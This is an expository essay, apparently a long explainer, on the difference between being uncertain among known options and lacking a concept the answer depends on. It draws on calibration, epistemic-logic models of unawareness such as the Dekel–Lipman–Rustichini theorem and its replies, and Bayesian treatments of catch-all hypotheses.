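# Being unsure among known options and lacking the concept an answer depends on

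## What is the difference between being unsure and lacking the concept?

A predictor, whether a person, a statistical model or a neural network, can fail to settle a question for two reasons. It may represent the right answer and whatever determines it, but have too little evidence to choose. Or the answer may depend on something the predictor doesn't represent at all. Philosophers and economists use "unawareness" to mean not having a possibility or concept in mind, as opposed to having it in mind and doubting it. The same problem arises in statistics as omitted variables, and in machine learning as classes absent from a model's training data. The two conditions are hard to tell apart because both can lead a predictor to give the same probability.

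Suppose a model predicts whether patients will recover on a certain drug. Half of all patients carry a particular gene variant. Patients with the variant recover 10% of the time, and patients without it recover 90% of the time. The model has no variable for genes. It uses only age, weight and blood pressure, which in this example are unrelated to both recovery and the variant. Its best prediction is the average over the two groups, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it outputs 50% for everyone. This is right on average, because about 500 of every 1,000 patients recover (450 without the variant and 50 with it).

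Now suppose another model has a variable for the variant and the correct recovery rate for each group, but nobody has tested the patient in question. It computes the same sum and outputs the same 50%, so a doctor who sees only the outputs cannot tell this fuller model from the gene-blind one. When a test result arrives, the fuller model's estimate moves to 90% or 10%. The gene-blind model cannot use the result because it has no variable for the variant.

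The option set is the answers or possibilities a model can represent and spread its confidence over. Both models have the same complete option set, "recovers" and "stays ill". A missing factor is something the right answer depends on but the model has no representation of. For the gene-blind model, the variant is a missing factor.

### Why being right on average does not help

Both models are calibrated. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made at 70% are right 70% of the time. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a philosophical paper on fairness in risk scores, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r, which means that a proportion r of the individuals who receive the score r have the outcome. The gene-blind model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every patient a score of 0.5, and half of them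 recover.

The gene-blind model is badly miscalibrated within groups. It predicts a 50% chance of recovery for everyone, but carriers recover 10% of the time and everyone else 90%. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because someone could collect the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong and call them a group. But checking calibration among carriers requires identifying the carriers, which the gene-blind model cannot do.

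*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller version of the problem. A calibrated predictor may put heads at 50% because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term grouping loss for the error that remains when a model groups together cases whose true probabilities differ. This measure is limited because it defines the true probabilities relative to the inputs the model receives. In the drug case, the grouping loss would be large if the model received genetic data and ignored them, but it is zero if the input contains no genetic data.

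Something similar happens in practice. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a test of the language model Jais on medical questions. Rescaling the model's confidence with a single fitted number cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the Arabic questions from 0.309 to 0.042. But the model then had nearly the same confidence on almost every question, close to its overall success rate. The margin between its top two answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 58 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The cause may well be weakness at medicine rather than a missing factor, but in either case the calibration figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

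### What counts as chance depends on the variables

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no ordinary source of information would tell them how the coin will land. Usage is looser than these definitions. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) finds fair agreement on what "aleatoric" means, while "epistemic" often covers everything else.

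It is tempting to say that the fuller model's 50% is epistemic and the gene-blind model's 50% is too, since a gene test would help in both cases. The gene-blind model's own accounts come out otherwise. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome Y given the variables x that a model has, and then work out what follows when the model omits a variable Z:

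Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²]

The left side is the total variance without Z. The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain for someone who had Z, and the second is the average squared error from leaving Z out. If recovery counts as 1 and failure as 0, an outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each gene group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the first term on the right. Each group's recovery rate differs from the average by 0.4, so the second term is 0.4² = 0.16. The two terms add up to 0.25.

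In the model that leaves out the gene, all of the 0.25 is chance. In the model that includes it, 0.09 is chance and 0.16 is ignorance that a test would remove. The patients are the same in both cases. Gruber and colleagues question whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise call the notions context-dependent, and give the example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate when a second is added.

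The fuller model's 0.09 may not be final either. Some enzyme might split it again, and the fuller model would then lack the enzyme as the other model lacks the gene. *On Individual Risk* (2014) raises the general difficulty by asking how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. The answer depends on which of Sam's characteristics one chooses to count. A new variable can even make a single case less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a property's recorded features put its chance of sale near zero, and adding that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards one half.

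A bigger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that with very flexible learners, such as deep neural networks, uncertainty about the type of model essentially disappears if we take the other assumptions for granted. Gruber and colleagues object that this requires all the relevant features to be present and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications. The objection is right in the drug example, because a network of any size that learns from records without genes will still end at 50%.

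So neither standard label fits a missing factor well. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate. The term is useful for a person who has that doubt, but the gene-blind model's 50% doesn't reflect any such doubt.

### A missing answer, a missing variable and an unfamiliar term

The gene-blind model has all the options but lacks the variable that decides between them. A model can also lack one of the possible answers. Suppose a few patients die of an allergic reaction to the drug, but the model's only options are "recovers" and "stays ill". However it divides its confidence between those two, it gives none to death. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention classification problems in which old classes disappear and new ones emerge over time, and imagine a coin toss to which a new rule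 adds a third result, "invalid".

An unfamiliar term in the question is a different problem. The doctor's note might describe the patient as a carrier but use a name for the variant that never occurred in the model's training data. The unfamiliar name is at least visible in the input, whereas every word of the question can be familiar when an answer or a variable is missing. An unfamiliar term may also be harmless, as when a manufacturer gives an old drug a new brand name and the right answer doesn't change.

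Two of these lacks match a distinction that the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson draw in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* between ways of becoming aware of more. In their example, a person wonders whether the local cinema will show a French or German film tonight, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If it then occurs to them that the film could be a drama, they add French drama and German drama to the set. This is expansion. Suppose instead they realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which matters because their French and German are poor. Each of the four possibilities then splits in two, giving eight, and this is refinement.

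Formally, each possibility amounts to a list of the basic propositions that are true in it, and its length is the number of propositions listed. Refinement and expansion both increase the number of possibilities. Refinement also makes at least some of them longer, as when "French, thriller" becomes "French, thriller, difficult", while expansion makes none of them longer.

In the drug example, learning of deaths from allergic reactions is expansion, because it adds a third outcome to the original two. Learning of the gene variant is refinement, because it splits the two possibilities into four (recovers with the variant, recovers without it, and so on). Learning what an unfamiliar term means might expand the possibilities, refine them or only supply a synonym. Expansion and refinement can also happen together. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who might realise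 at the same moment that the landlord could sell the flat, which is expansion, and that interest rates could rise, which is refinement.

The two gaps need different fixes. Adding a catch-all option, "none of the possibilities I have listed", would cover a death from allergy. It would not help with the variant, because every patient who survives still either recovers or stays ill.

### Lacking a concept and merely not using it

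Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. An agent is aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, therefore count as unaware, but so does someone who forgets to consider health when choosing a career. Steele and Stefánsson accept this, and say that in decision-making the line between having limited concepts and being absent-minded is far from sharp.

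The distinction is still useful for judging a model, because the variant can fail to influence a prediction for several reasons, and it is a missing factor only when the model has no representation of it. Nobody may have tested the patient, or the person who wrote the prompt may have left out a result that is in the patient's file. Or the model's training may have covered the variant thoroughly, but nothing in the question brings it into play, which is the closest case to forgetting. For example, a language model trained on many genetics textbooks could still answer a question about dosage without considering genes. In all these cases the model has the concept. A model that represents the variant but has no data linking it to this particular drug also has the concept. Its problem is ordinary ignorance, which records with the variant filled in would fix.

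A reminder is a rough way to tell whether a model has forgotten a concept or lacks it. "Consider the patient's genes" may be enough for a model that has the concept but won't help one that lacks it. The test is rough because a long reminder can teach the concept. Three paragraphs on what genes are and how this variant blocks the drug might let a model build the concept from ones it already has. Steele and Stefánsson's historical cases also differ in whether the new concept was built from existing ones. The global greenhouse effect was a new combination of older concepts, whereas the electron was entirely new.

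### What each condition calls for

More records of the kind it already has will not bring the gene-blind model closer to the 90% and 10% recovery rates that describe actual patients. They only make its 50% estimate more precise, with a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 patients and half a point after 10,000. The fuller model already has a variable for the gene and needs only the new patient's value.

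Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a result that makes part of this exact. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin decides the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where outcomes are random however the coin fell. No amount of this data reduces the uncertainty about the first region, but a single observation there removes it. Young calls this uncertainty mechanism-reducible, meaning that it can be removed only by changing where the data come from. Similarly, a million records of other people will not show whether the untested patient carries the variant. But Young's calculation starts with probabilities for the hidden coin, so anyone doing it already has the coin as a variable and can work out where to look. The gene-blind model has no variable for the gene, so the same calculation would not show that there is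 anything to look for.

Methods for deciding what to measure next have the same problem. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) distinguishes active learning, which selects further cases to observe and label, from active feature acquisition, which selects further variables to collect. Even active feature acquisition, when it selects from a list of candidate variables, can find the variant only if somebody has put it on the list. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) similarly argues that current AI agents treat ignorance as uncertainty over variables they already represent. Low uncertainty then shows only that the agent is confident within its own picture of the task.

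Suppose the drug has unpleasant side effects, and a doctor will prescribe it only when the chance of recovery is above 60%. Both models put the chance at 50%, so the doctor prescribes nothing with either. A rule that withheld any answer below a set confidence would also treat the two models alike. But the fuller model, unlike the gene-blind one, gives the doctor a reason to test for the variant. Half the patients turn out not to carry it, the doctor treats them, and 90% of them recover.

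## Can anyone know that they lack a concept without having it?

Suppose a doctor, like the gene-blind model, has never come across the idea of a gene variant. The doctor cannot think "I have no concept of this variant", because the thought already contains the concept. Plato's dialogue *Meno* has a similar puzzle. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something when they don't know at all what it is, or recognise it if they happen to find it.

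People often seem to know that they lack concepts. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist expects the specialist to think of things that the family doctor could not. Economists and logicians have tried to model such agents, and the best-known result is a proof that the standard kind of model cannot represent them.

### The impossibility theorem

The standard model starts from a state space, written Ω, which is a set of complete descriptions of how things might be. In the drug example, the patient recovers or stays ill, and either carries the variant or does not, which gives four states. A full model would split these further, according to what the doctor knows. An event is a set of states, so "the patient carries the variant" is the set of all states in which the patient carries it. The event Ω contains every state, so it is true whatever happens, while the empty event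 ∅ is never true. The event ¬E, or "not E", contains all the states outside E.

K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Both sets are themselves events, so one can apply the operators K and U to them. For example, K(U(E)) is the set of states in which the agent knows that they are unaware of E.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that a few mild conditions on these operators conflict. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, lists four:

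- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they don't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E), where ⊆ means that every state on the left is also on the right, and ∩ means "and".
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event, so K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU reflection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
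- Necessitation: an agent always knows the event that is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω.

Dekel and colleagues support plausibility with the example of a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. They argue for KU introspection on the grounds that anyone who knew they were unaware of E would have E in mind, and so would be aware of it.

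Together the four conditions imply that U(E) = ∅ for every event E, which means that no agent is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose that in some state the doctor is unaware of the variant. By AU reflection, the doctor is also unaware of this unawareness, U(E). Plausibility holds for every event, including U(E), so the doctor does not know ¬K(U(E)), the event that they don't know they are unaware of the variant. But by KU introspection, the doctor never knows that they are unaware of the variant, so ¬K(U(E)) is true in every state and is the same event as Ω. The doctor therefore does not know Ω. This contradicts necessitation, by which everybody knows Ω in every state, so there is no state in which the doctor is unaware of the variant.

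Weakening necessitation does not help much, because the other three conditions already imply that an agent who is unaware of an event does not know Ω (U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω)). Dekel and colleagues try two replacements. The first assumes that agents know whatever follows from what they know. Every event implies Ω, so an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing. The second assumes that an agent who is aware of any event knows Ω, as someone who has thought of rain knows that if it rains, it rains. Then an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

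### Where the paradox enters

The paradox enters at the step that replaces ¬K(U(E)) with Ω, the set of all states. "The doctor does not know that they are unaware of the variant" and "it is raining or it is not" are both true in every state, so they are the same event in the state space, even though only the first is about the variant. In this model, a doctor who knows the second sentence therefore automatically knows the first.

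Dekel and colleagues trace this to two assumptions. One is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The other, which they call event sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They also point out that the states serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. An agent who lacks a concept ought to have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

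Without AU reflection, a person can be aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of. This happens in a model discussed by Dekel and colleagues, in which Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson listens for intruders at night. If a man breaks in the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in the cat howls. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so on a quiet night he still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody may have broken in. He doesn't know that a man has broken in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. This is true only on a quiet night, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "nobody came". Watson is aware of that event, and is therefore aware that he is unaware of a human intruder. Dekel and colleagues find this completely unreasonable, although they think it quite plausible that Watson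 knows there is something he is unaware of.

### Replies to the theorem

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) replace the single state space with a lattice, an ordered family of spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies. In the drug example, states in the richest space mention the variant, while a poorer space has only "recovers" and "stays ill". Each state in the richest space projects onto the state in the poorer space that leaves the variant out. The true state can be in the richest space while every state the doctor considers possible is in the poorer one, where "the patient carries the variant" is neither true nor false.

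In the lattice, the proof fails at the step from ¬K(U(E)) to Ω, because each vocabulary has its own contradiction and its own trivial truth. The statement that the doctor doesn't know they are unaware of the variant is true in every state that can mention the variant, but not in states whose vocabulary is too poor to mention it. The doctor can therefore fail to know this statement and still know what is true in every state of every space.

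The lattice also lets one agent know what another lacks. In an example Schipper uses, a firm is worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, but each knows the other is unaware of the one they have thought of. The owner considers values of $80 and $100, and the buyer considers $100 and $120, so both may be happy to trade at $100.

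In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) objects that the lattice gives up the ordinary logic of events. His model weakens plausibility instead. The proof uses only one part of plausibility, that an agent who is unaware of E does not know that they don't know E. Suppose nobody could ever know E. Then "the agent does not know E" is true in every state, so it is the same event as Ω, which the agent does know, perhaps by thinking "it is raining or it is not". Plausibility would then imply that every agent is aware of every unknowable event. Holliday compares this to supposing that a student who is aware of a number must also be aware of any other number from which one could calculate it.

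Holliday therefore drops this part of plausibility wherever ¬K(E) is Ω. The proof no longer works, because it applied this part to U(E), and under KU introspection nobody can know U(E). Holliday then constructs models that meet all the other conditions and still contain unaware agents. The states in these models are partial, so one state can specify that the patient recovers without specifying the variant, while a finer state specifies both. An unaware agent has some of the coarser states in mind but not the finer ones.

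Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem doesn't rule out unawareness even in standard state spaces. They distinguish real states, which represent the situations a modeller wants to describe, from states included only to specify what the agent knows. For example, to model rational people who think each other irrational, a modeller must include states in which people are irrational, without predicting that anyone is. The proof assumes that the conditions on unawareness hold in every state, but the arguments for those conditions support them only in real states.

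The conditions themselves give a reason to restrict them. AU reflection and plausibility imply that the unaware doctor does not know that they don't know about their unawareness. In these models, an agent does not know something if it is false in at least one state the agent considers possible. The model must therefore include a state in which the doctor does know that they are unaware of the variant, which violates KU introspection.

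Fritz and Lederman give a model with three states: a real state α and two others, ω₁ and ω₂. In α the agent considers all three states possible, in ω₁ only ω₁, and in ω₂ only ω₂. Let E be the event {α, ω₁}, and let the agent be unaware of E in exactly those two states. Then U(E) is the same event as E, so AU reflection holds for it. In α the agent doesn't know E, because ω₂ lies outside it, and doesn't know that they don't know E, because in ω₁ they do know it. They also don't know that they are unaware of E, because in ω₂ they are aware of it. So all four conditions hold in α, where the agent is unaware of E. KU introspection fails only in ω₁, where the agent knows E and, since U(E) is the same event, also knows that they are unaware of E.

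This is a good answer to the theorem as stated, but it fails if awareness follows some other rules that economists often assume. Suppose that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of F, and that anyone aware of "not E" is aware of E. Then an agent who is aware of any event is aware of all of them, even if the rules hold only in real states. If the agent is aware of E, which is the same event as E ∩ Ω, they are aware of Ω. Ω is "not ∅", so they are also aware of ∅. And ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F, so they are aware of F, whatever F is. Fritz and Lederman reject the rule about "and". Someone with no concept of a black hole can still conceive of there both being a sheep and not being one. That event is ∅, the same event as there both being a black hole and not being one, so the rule would imply that they are aware of the event that there is a black hole.

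### "I am unaware of this" and "there is something I am unaware of"

In all three replies, the doctor in the real situation still cannot know that they are unaware of the variant in particular, but they might know that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* gives a logic that can express this difference.

The logic has two kinds of knowledge. An agent implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state they consider possible, and explicitly knows it if they are also aware of the statement. Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, as if Newton had said that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. Explicit knowledge is what matters for the puzzle. If X stands for "the agent explicitly knows", A for "the agent is aware of" and ∃x for "there is some statement x such that", the two claims are:

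X(∃x ¬A x): the agent knows that there is something they are unaware of.

∃x X(¬A x): there is something that the agent knows they are unaware of.

The two claims differ in the same way as knowing that somebody won the lottery and knowing who won. The claim that begins with ∃x could be true only if the agent were aware of a sentence containing the missing concept. The sentence inside X(∃x ¬A x) has only a variable where the concept would go, so an agent can have that sentence in mind without having the concept. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, an investor has never considered that Amazon might be about to announce a large rise in earnings, but explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something the investor is not.

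In a four-state model from Fritz and Lederman, an agent knows that they lack some concept, but there is no particular concept that they know they lack. In state 1, the agent considers all four states possible. They can tell state 1 from the rest, but lack the concepts to tell states 2, 3 and 4 apart. In state 2, they would also have a concept that picks out state 2, but none that separates 3 from 4. Likewise, they would have no concept that separates 2 from 4 in state 3, or 2 from 3 in state 4. So the agent lacks some distinction in every state they consider possible, but they lack no single distinction in all of them.

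Halpern and Rêgo's earlier logic had the flaw that, under the usual assumptions about awareness, agents always knew whether they lacked any concepts. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) removes this flaw by giving each state its own language. Suppose a doctor thinks only in terms of age, weight and blood pressure. The doctor considers two states possible, one whose language contains only those terms and one whose language contains a further term. The doctor has the same concepts in both states, and so can be unsure whether they are missing any. This seems closer to the position people are usually in.

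### What the general statement leaves out

Awareness of unawareness means believing that there is some relevant possibility one has not conceived, without being able to say which. The statement "There is something I am unaware of" is weaker because the missing thing need not be relevant. A doctor who lacks the concept of the variant could truthfully say it, but so could a doctor who knows all about the variant and lacks only some concept from tax law. Only the first doctor's 50% estimate leaves out a relevant factor. Since nobody has every concept, a person could truthfully add the statement to every answer, so it does not help identify which answers to distrust.

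It also leaves open whether the missing thing is another possible answer or a variable. Two further questions are how much probability to assign to the belief and whether an agent's choices would reveal it.

The family doctor's belief is more useful because it is about a particular person. Halpern and Rêgo's formula for such cases is that another agent is aware of something I am not. The family doctor also expects the missing ideas to matter for this patient's treatment, and so knows which patient to refer and to whom. This partly answers Meno's question, because one can search for something under a description such as "whatever the specialist would check" and learn the concept when the specialist explains it.

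A word can also let someone identify a concept they lack. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor 50 years before their paper was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, and she could have used the word to say exactly which concept she lacked. The gene-blind model can't do this, because its inputs contain neither a word for the variant nor any sign that somebody else knows about it.

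### Ignorance as not grasping a topic

Recent work in logic treats lacking a concept as one way of being ignorant. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) assign each sentence a topic and each agent a set of topics they grasp. They count an agent as ignorant of whether a sentence is true if the agent does not grasp its topic, or if the sentence is true in some of the states the agent considers possible and false in others.

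Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III, the seventeenth-century king of England. William knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. The longer sentence "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" adds only a trivial truth. The two sentences are therefore logically equivalent, and a standard state space treats them as one event. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic, William is ignorant only of the longer one, because its topic includes nuclear war. Event sufficiency, one of the two assumptions that Dekel and colleagues identified, therefore fails in this logic.

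In the drug example, a doctor who knows about the variant but has not tested the patient is ignorant of whether the patient carries it, and so is a doctor who has never heard of the variant. The logic distinguishes them using the trivial sentence "the patient carries the variant or does not". Only the second doctor is ignorant of this sentence, because they do not grasp its topic. Heifetz and colleagues have a matching result for their lattice, where an agent is aware of an event exactly when they know the trivial truth in that event's vocabulary.

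A statement that someone is ignorant of something has the same topic as the thing itself. So the doctor who has never heard of the variant is also ignorant of whether they are ignorant about it, much as AU reflection requires. The language has no equivalent of "there is some topic", so it cannot express the general belief that there is some topic one is unaware of, which Halpern and Rêgo's logic can express.

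Asking the doctor whether the trivial sentence is true would not show whether the doctor has the concept. Kubyshkina and Petrolo note that William might well have judged "it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war" to be true if shown it. He could not, however, have started the reasoning that leads to it. A doctor who has never heard of gene variants could likewise agree, just from the form of the sentence, that the patient either carries this one or does not.

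## Can probability be set aside for possibilities nobody has conceived?

A doctor who suspects that the right diagnosis is missing from a list of possibilities can add a catch-all, "none of these". To calculate with it, the doctor must give it a probability. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anything could justify one number over another. Statisticians can estimate this probability from data, but only when the missing possibility is a new kind of outcome and new cases resemble old ones.

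### The catch-all in Bayes' rule

Suppose a patient is still ill after a month on the drug. The doctor can think of two explanations: the patient skipped tablets (A), or the dose was too low (B). The catch-all, C, is that neither is right. When a blood test gives a result E, Bayes' rule turns the doctor's earlier probabilities into new ones:

P(A | E) = P(E | A)P(A) / [P(E | A)P(A) + P(E | B)P(B) + P(E | C)P(C)]

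P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before the test. P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this result if A is true.

Suppose the doctor starts with 45% on A (the patient skips tablets), 45% on B (the dose is too low) and 10% on C (an explanation nobody has stated). The test result occurs in 20% of patients who skip tablets and in 10% of those on too low a dose. The doctor has no figure for how often it occurs under C, because nobody can derive a definite prediction from an unstated explanation. If the doctor guesses 10%, A rises to 62% and C falls to 7%. If the doctor guesses 90%, A falls to 40% and C rises to 40%. Whether the test supports A or counts against it therefore depends on the guess about C.

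P(E | C) is an average of the likelihoods of all the explanations that C covers, weighted by how probable each would be if C were true. Nobody has stated those explanations, so nobody can supply the likelihoods or the weights. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces this complaint to the philosophers Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all in 1970, and Wesley Salmon, who wrote in 1990 of its "utter intractability".

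Leaving out the catch-all causes a different problem. A and B must then share the whole 100%, so any explanation the doctor thinks of later starts at zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, shows that evidence can never raise its probability. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is P(H and E)/P(E), and P(H and E) cannot be larger than P(H), which is zero. By this reasoning, no observation could have supported general relativity, because nineteenth-century physicists had left no probability for it.

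The doctor's guess about C does not affect the comparison between A and B. A is twice as probable as B in both calculations above, because their ratio depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore proposed in 2016 that the catch-all should have an indefinite probability, or none at all. Romanovskiy prefers this to other treatments of the catch-all, but argues that nobody has shown that a rational agent must always include one.

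But a ratio is often not enough for a decision. Suppose a doctor will prescribe a drug only if the chance of recovery is above 60%, and knows only that recovery is twice as probable as staying ill. The chance of recovery is 67% if there is no third outcome, but 33% if some unstated outcome has a 50% chance.

### Sharing all the probability among known options

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson have an agent divide 100% of its probability among only the options it is aware of at the time. When the agent becomes aware of more, it divides the 100% again over a new set of possibilities that replaces the old one. A new option therefore doesn't have to start at zero, but the agent needs some way to choose the new probabilities.

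The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward in 2013. It keeps the ratios between old options the same. If P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after awareness grows, and A and B are incompatible options that both had some probability, then:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

In the cinema example, suppose someone puts thriller at 60% and comedy at 40%, and then realises that the film could be a drama. If they give drama 20%, thriller falls to 48% and comedy to 32%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. The rule applies to simple options such as "thriller" but not to negations such as "not a thriller", because the split between those two has to change from 60:40 to 48:52. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability drama should get, since giving it 1% or 90% would preserve the ratio too.

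Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under the restrictive assumptions its advocates make, but deny that rationality requires it in general. A new idea can change how the old options relate to each other and to the evidence. Suppose the doctor thinks skipped tablets are twice as likely as too low a dose, mainly because the patient's blood contained no trace of the drug. The doctor then learns that some people have an enzyme that clears the drug within hours. This would easily explain the blood result in a patient who took every tablet but needed a larger dose. Too low a dose should therefore become more likely relative to skipped tablets, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at 2 to 1.

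A defender could reply that the doctor is reinterpreting old evidence, which is a separate step from becoming aware of the enzyme. Steele and Stefánsson answer that growing awareness makes it unclear which commitments are old and which are new. A conservative rule then has nothing definite to hold fixed, because no clear set of beliefs is unaffected by the new idea.

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after someone has thought of the new option. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can also predict that their awareness will grow, without predicting its content. Their example, modelled on an Australian episode of the 1920s, is a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. The conservationist thinks only about whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that the moth itself will become a pest.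 The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other species introduced to control pests in Australia turned out less well. Anyone who knows that record can expect the next introduction to bring something unforeseen. For agents who expect such surprises, Steele and Stefánsson do allow a catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects they have left out.

### Awareness growth as finer discernment

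De Canson thinks this exception should be the rule. In standard decision theory, someone who is certain of a claim should be willing to stake anything on it. De Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that a person who can name only thrillers and comedies, and divides 100% of their probability between them, would have to be willing to bet their life that a film is one or the other. This is absurd, because being unable to name a third genre is different from believing there isn't one. Taking the bet would be rational, from the person's own perspective, only if they positively believed a third genre was impossible.

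De Canson argues that ordinary probability theory already contains the catch-all. Anyone who gives a probability to "novel or poems" must give the remainder to its negation, just as anyone who puts rain at 30% puts no rain at 70%. De Canson imagines a person who receives a wrapped book and has never heard of short stories. Their options are "novel", "poems" and "other". When they learn about short stories, "other" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. The person can now tell apart books they previously lumped together. On this view, all growth of awareness is refinement of this kind, with no need for expansion.

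De Canson also rejects the objection that nobody can justify a probability for "other", because one can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is probably something stranger than a novel or a book of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can expect the current ones to fail too. Named hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A layperson who hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two candidates for a fundamental theory of physics may have no more idea what they claim than what "something else" would claim.

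These examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, but they give less support for assigning it a likelihood. Suppose the person finds that the parcel weighs 200 grams. They know roughly what novels and volumes of poems weigh, but they can't infer a particular weight for "other" from the giver's taste for the experimental. De Canson could fairly answer that many named hypotheses have vague likelihoods too. That is a good reason not to ban the catch-all, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between 10% and 90% for the blood test.

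In the wrapped book example, the catch-all does not help if the person realises that the book could be a hardback or a paperback, just as it did not help with the gene variant. All three options, including "other", split in two.

### How much people leave for "all other problems"

Psychologists have tested how well people judge a catch-all category. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) showed people a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

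The group with the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. That 39% should have moved to "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have.

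Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram's cover story was, and separately observed people generating causes themselves. The main reason was that people did not think of the missing causes.

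The people in the 1978 study presumably knew that cars have ignition systems, so they were closer to forgetting a concept than to lacking one. But if the probability people give a catch-all category depends on how easily they can think of things to put in it, they will probably give far too little to causes that nobody has conceived. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to that probability, which is a reason to prefer a record of past surprises where one exists.

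### Counting the kinds seen only once

Suppose a clinic has recorded the diagnoses of 999 patients, and 49 diseases appear in the records exactly once. How likely is the next patient to have a disease that is not in the records?

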